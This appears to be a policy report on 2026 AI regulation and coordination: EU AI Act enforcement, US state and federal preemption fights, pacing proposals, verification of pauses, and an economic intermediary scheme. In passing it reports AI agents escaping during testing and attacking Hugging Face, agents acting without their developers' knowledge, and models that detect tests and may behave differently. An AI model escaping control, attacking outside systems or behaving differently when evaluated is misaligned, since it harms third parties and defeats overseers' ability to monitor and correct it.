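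The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last meant only for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, which applies whether or not it signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48. Meta declined when the code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it complies, as does xAI on transparency and copyright.

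California's law relies much more on what companies choose to promise. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts when it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it would count only under another part of the definition, such as the one for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

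The fines differ even more than the duties. The European maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. In the example of the two companies, a 3% chance of that fine would outweigh the €15 million gained by skipping the tests. California's $1 million fine would not, even if the state caught every offender, unless the attorney general counted many separate violations. California's law therefore has to work mainly through publicity and whistleblowers. These matter to a company with a reputation to protect, but probably less to one that customers already regard as careless.

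### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the European Commission could punish violations. During that year, the Commission's AI Office held technical discussions with developers, and the Commission says it will still try such discussions first. If they don't settle a problem, the office can demand information, test the model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, or fine the company. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

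The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting these powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the informal discussions. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

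The second set of questions concerns the subject on which the Transparency Index found developers most secretive. The law has already made some of them publish forms that they probably would not have written otherwise, but readers may learn little from them, as OpenAI's vague summary for GPT-6 Astra showed. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and until the Commission or a court decides what that means, a developer with secrets to keep will probably interpret that phrase as loosely as it can defend.

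The incidents with escaped agents are a harder test of the law. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

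Any law based on self-reporting has a serious weakness, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents. Better monitoring would help, but it also gives a company more incidents to report, so a careless developer may look safer in the reports than a careful one.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The law exempts some research, and a company could argue that testing an unreleased model is research. But Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to unnamed people familiar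 with the matter, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Four months is too short to judge the law by its fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under another law, the Digital Markets Act, so it is evidently willing to punish a large American company. But the fine came more than two years after that law's main duties began, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version in less than 11 weeks. Such a late fine can still deter a company that plans ahead, but only the power to restrict or withdraw a model can stop the release that caused the problem. To use that power, the Commission needs staff who can judge a model quickly.

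The EU AI Office may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The office has a panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. But developers employ far more engineers than the office, so it will continue to depend on them for most of its evidence.

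### Why Europe postponed part of its law

The EU originally planned to apply its duties for high-risk AI from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025 to save businesses money and encourage innovation.

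The official reasons for the delay are practical. A law may require a hiring tool to be accurate and free of harmful bias, but engineers need to know how accurate it must be and how to measure bias. European standards bodies were supposed to specify both, and a company that follows their standards can presume that it complies. The standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and the procedures for checking compliance. A company would have had to guess what the rules meant and perhaps rebuild its product when the standards arrived. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so keeping the original date might have favoured the largest suppliers.

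This is a good argument for some delay but a weaker one for fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. The final law sets dates whether or not the standards are ready. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will hear the same argument for another delay. If they agree to it, a company that prepared early will have paid for work its competitors put off twice.

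The delay mostly harms job applicants and borrowers. Europe's privacy and anti-discrimination laws still protect them, but those laws don't generally require a company to test a tool for bias before using it. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later changes its design significantly. The exception is systems for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the new protections. This gives makers a reason to rush products to market before the deadline, which is the kind of haste the law was meant to discourage.

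The amendments also weakened a few other duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now they only have to take measures that support this, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Smaller companies may also submit simpler documentation.

Although the package relaxed some rules, it also added new ones, and it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. It gave the AI Office power to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that don't cooperate. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover,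 according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The text mentions competitiveness, but in a passage about companies that have to follow several sets of product rules at once. That doesn't show that rivalry with America or China caused the delay, and the missing standards would have been a problem even without that rivalry.

### Will Congress override the states?

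US states wrote their own AI laws because Congress had not. By the end of November 2026 no federal law overrode them, though the federal government had tried several times to weaken them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Neither the task force nor the funding limits can cancel a state law, because only Congress or the courts can do that, as the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

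States can still back down on AI regulation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, but they don't fully explain the change, because Colorado's governor had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws since 2025.

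Congress is now debating how a federal law would affect stronger state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois's audit requirement could have been among the first state rules it blocked.

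In November, Trahan revised her plan so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Democrats will control both houses from January, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The full text is not yet public. Deciding which state laws count as stricter may be difficult when one law requires tougher audits and another requires faster incident reports.

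Industry argues for a single rule on the grounds that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gave a good example at a December debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states require online services to check users' ages while restricting the personal data that would let them do it. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

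The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier safety. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count, but very few are about catastrophic risk. California's and New York's laws cover much the same companies and impose similar duties, so a developer can write one safety plan for both. A federal minimum would still help, because it would also bind developers in states that have passed nothing. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind the failed bill, had a fair objection to a three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. During that time, a state would be unable to respond to dangers that Congress hadn't foreseen.

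### Governments under the same pressure

Governments face a version of the companies' dilemma. Each may want AI to be safe everywhere but fear that strict rules at home will send investment, talent and military advantage to a rival. France is the clearest European example. In 2022 it proposed extending the planned AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and called for self-regulation, so that Europe could compete in "the global race of AI". In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that high compliance costs could "kill" the company (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

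Kraus finds a similar change at international meetings. In 2023 the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, drew up a code of conduct that told developers to test for biological threats. The G7's 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety". At the Paris AI summit that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on AI ethics. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still tests models for dangerous abilities but said it would no longer study bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was also given the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

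The United States was already competing with China under President Biden, whose administration restricted exports of advanced chips. It also held talks with China on AI, and the two countries agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. The Trump administration put more weight on winning. It announced its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race", and the plan says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

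Some of this change would probably have happened without the race. Kraus also mentions lobbying, growing evidence that AI is useful, and the Trump administration's distrust of international bodies. Many Republicans suspect that "safety" is a cover for left-wing policy on speech and race, a concern unrelated to China. France's reversal is better evidence that competition influenced policy, because it came before Trump's return and the government gave competition as its reason.

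The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped by then. A government that feared losing the race above all would be unlikely to sell its rival the most important equipment. This suggests that "we must beat China" is partly an argument that companies and officials use when it suits them. People who want fewer rules can use it, and in November members of both parties used it to demand stricter export controls.

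People who claim that regulation would give China the lead also tend to overlook China's own rules. Since 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules mainly concern political content and do much less about the dangers that American safety frameworks cover. But they slow Chinese companies down, and the government accepts this because it wants the control.

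Companies have a stake in how governments see the race. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A rule that made open release difficult would protect their sales. The warnings could still be true, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at who benefits from each clause of a law. In the example of the two companies, a rule that binds both also raises the earnings of both.

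Governments can also move towards stricter rules, and several have done so since Kraus wrote. In an NBC exit poll for the 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Elected leaders therefore have a reason for caution that applies less to the heads of AI companies.

Both pressures affect the Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal proceedings could increase that tension. If the Commission held back to avoid a trade dispute, developers would learn that a fine of 3% of turnover is negotiable. If it went ahead, it would be fining two of the companies that disclosed their incidents, so it would need to treat concealment much more harshly than the incidents themselves to avoid discouraging disclosure.

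## Can developers agree to slow down together?

Laws take years to pass and apply only within borders, so in 2026 the heads of several frontier developers began to talk about pacing, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. In formal models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, companies that would race if each acted alone can sometimes all do better by holding back together. By December the developers had produced a letter, an essay, two pledges, an accord and a plan for a new organisation, but none of these limits how fast anyone may build stronger models.

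### The staff letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and their number had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. The signers said that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

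The letter is not binding, and no signer promised to slow down or refuse work. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because signing with an employer's approval takes little courage, the letter is weak evidence of a staff revolt and better evidence that the companies themselves see a problem that none of them can solve alone.

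On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to coordinate the pace of their work. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An extra year or two of safety work, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

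1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first step has produced commitments. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that Anthropic adopted it on its own and promised outside evaluators permanent access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. OpenAI's progress by then is less clear.

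Evaluators with this access can examine how a company trains its models, which outsiders can't learn from a system card. They might have raised the alarm about OpenAI's agents in May, when staff first saw the agents using a message board. But as Amodei describes the role, evaluators verify, report and assess, and don't decide whether a training run continues. They also check a company against its own stated practices, which the company can rewrite.

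Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier development. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His turn to legislation suggests he doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough.

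### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check it independently and a committee of the board oversee the whole process.

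Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who visits to check a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. The accord also doesn't mention speed, so a company could meet all four of its conditions and still release models twice as often.

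No Chinese or European developer signed the accord, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed it but rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards because he thinks each company should answer for its own products.

### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed one with US government backing. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

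Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight of their planned safety body. By late September they intended to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write benchmarks for the safety promises the companies have already made, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), which also reports that they had approached a former White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, to run it. They had not decided whether it would test models itself. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

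The planned AI body is less comparable to FINRA without government backing. American brokers generally have to join FINRA, which operates under a federal agency's supervision and can fine them or bar them from the industry. A developer could leave the AI body whenever membership became inconvenient.

### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down needs a measurable limit. Without one, each company can say it is slowing down and mean something different. The obvious candidate is the computing power used in training, which laws in California and Europe already use to decide which models they cover. But a fixed cap weakens over time. If better methods triple what developers get from the same computing power each year, a cap left unchanged for two years allows a ninefold gain. A limit on test scores avoids this problem, but some models can now detect when they are being tested and may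 behave differently.

The companies must also be able to detect hidden progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing survives only if rivals discover cheating within about three months. Evaluators working inside each company could report cheating sooner than that, and could keep the company's methods secret by telling the other members only whether it is over the limit.

Finally, a company that cheats must expect to lose more than it gains. Rivals can impose this loss by racing again, but that harms everyone. A government can fine the cheat, or the companies could each place a large deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they cheat. The fine or deposit must be larger if evaluators catch fewer cheats.

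| Proposal | Measurable limit | Way to detect hidden progress | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | None, though it asks for tools that could support one | None | None |
| Evaluator pledges | None | Strong at Anthropic, if evaluators may tell outsiders what they see | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's proposed law | Speed limits | Evaluators and audits | Whatever penalty Congress chooses |
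| White House accord | None | An outside auditor for each company | Bad publicity |
| Standards body | Perhaps benchmarks for existing promises | Perhaps its own tests | Unknown |

An older design, proposed by Alaga and Schuett in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), has a clearer trigger than any of these. Whenever a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would stop certain work, and the others would stop related work until adequate safeguards were in place. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, which also helps with detection. The scheme depends on the quality of the tests, because a danger that no test covers would not trigger a pause.

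### Would it be a cartel?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and in the United States good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because an industry can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

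EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The case is a warning for standards bodies as well as for agreements to slow down, because rivals who meet to set a standard can settle on a low one.

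Part of what supporters of pacing propose carries little legal risk, because admitting evaluators or sharing safety tests doesn't restrict what anyone sells. An agreement on speed is much riskier, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Congress could also write the limit into law, and companies that obey a law are not running a cartel. The choice to build a standards body without government oversight makes pacing harder to defend, because it leaves three of the largest competitors writing rules for their market with no public official to stop them from favouring themselves.

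### Would it protect the leaders from cheaper models?

The suspicion that safety laws shield large developers from cheaper open models applies to pacing too. Shared rules can have that effect. Evaluators and audits that cost $20 million a year would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would take a fifth of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. The most suspicion falls on Anthropic, which did not sign an open letter supporting open models that July. It answered that it had never advocated banning them, according to Willison, but it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, which is one way cheaper rivals catch up.

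A speed limit on the strongest models narrows the leaders' advantage, because others go on learning from their published work. Rules against distillation or open release protect the leaders much more directly. The objection that safety measures protect the leaders is therefore fair against some of the measures Anthropic supports, but weak against pacing itself. Developers could also address much of this objection by applying the limit only to very large training runs and giving smaller companies seats on the body that sets it.

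### Would China catch up, and could anyone tell?

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports and better protect models against theft. The two governments have so far agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but not on any limit.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the follower is six months behind. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader. That flow shrinks as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These results support Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls, and they also mean that an American pause without China would have to be short.

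If both countries stop, each can gain by secretly starting again. Inspections can deter this only if they find the cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries keep the agreement, so a follower that secretly restarts could reach the frozen frontier faster each month. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and inspections become more expensive because they have to be quicker. In the central example, after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

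| Change to Gan's example | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out more safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

A plan by the AI Futures Project calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. Gan's figures rest on assumed national payoffs and an invented scenario, so the exact number of months means little. The mechanism is more convincing. Growth in the number of chips shortens the warning time, which suggests that an agreement should also slow the installation of new ones. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which could make real governments less willing to sign.

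Large data centres are harder to hide than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates verification into three problems: keeping countries inside the agreement, controlling who obtains chips, and finding hidden computing capacity. As violations require less computing, the search for hidden capacity is the first to fail, and it is unclear whether present methods could find a facility the size of a single rack. Chip controls also do not cover progress that comes from better AI methods, so the agreement examined in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) restricts research as well. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still serve existing models but could not try to build more capable ones, and inspectors from some of the signatory countries would check compliance.

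Evaluators could verify a short pause among a few American companies, at least to some extent, because they can enter the companies' offices and the largest data centres are known. Verifying a long pause between two states that distrust each other would be much harder, and perhaps nearly impossible.

### A paid intermediary

Some economists would rather change companies' incentives to race than enforce a pause. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes an organisation that AI companies could choose to join. It would arrange cooperation between them, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm other people.

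Kapelko takes the race itself from a 2025 model by Tan. Let V be the value of the market, of which the first company to launch gets a share 1 − S and the second gets S. The AI works safely with probability π. Otherwise both companies lose D. Launching first costs I. A company prefers being first to being second once V exceeds

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

but launching first is profitable only once V exceeds

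(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

With S = 0.2, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, these values are about 21 and 47. At V = 30, a company expects to lose 10.8 if it launches first and 15.2 if it launches second, so both race to launch first even though they expect a loss. If safety research raises π above about 0.967, this range disappears, and no company has a reason to launch at an expected loss. The intermediary's fees are supposed to pay for that research.

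Companies would join because cooperation is profitable. Suppose two companies, each worth 100, would both gain 10% by sharing computing power, data and some design ideas. If they arranged this themselves at a cost of 12, each would keep 4 of the combined gain of 20. If the intermediary arranged it for a fee of 4, each would keep 8. Once they know each other, they could save 2 each by avoiding the fee, but a company that the intermediary caught would lose all its future deals, each worth 8 to it. With one deal in each period, cheating is profitable only for a company that values next period's earnings at less than a fifth of this period's.

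Most of the 2026 proposals lack a real penalty like this for breaking the agreement. But the calculation assumes that the intermediary notices the private deal. Two companies exchanging ideas could be hard to catch, and American competition authorities might object to the arrangement even if everyone pays.

The scheme's weakest assumption is that the money buys safety without also making models more capable. Sharing resources already speeds up the race, and Kapelko sets the fee to match the extra harm this is expected to cause. If some of the research also speeds up the race, the harm grows with every deal. Kapelko derives the largest share of the money that can leak in this way before the scheme fails:

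τGa ÷ (τGa + Lk)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research before launch, G is the natural logarithm of the factor by which V must still grow before racing begins, and L measures how much safety is still missing. The parameters a and k measure how strongly money affects safety and capabilities, respectively. In the example above, L is about 3.4. With two years of research, a market that still has to double in value, and a equal to k, the limit is 29%, beyond which no number of deals is enough.

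A leak of that size is easy to imagine. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models safer, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results don't closely track models' general ability. But Kapelko accepts that present methods can't remove some of the leak, and that researchers disagree about how to judge work on understanding a model's internals. By Kapelko's reasoning, having a well-funded intermediary that exceeds the limit is worse than having no intermediary.
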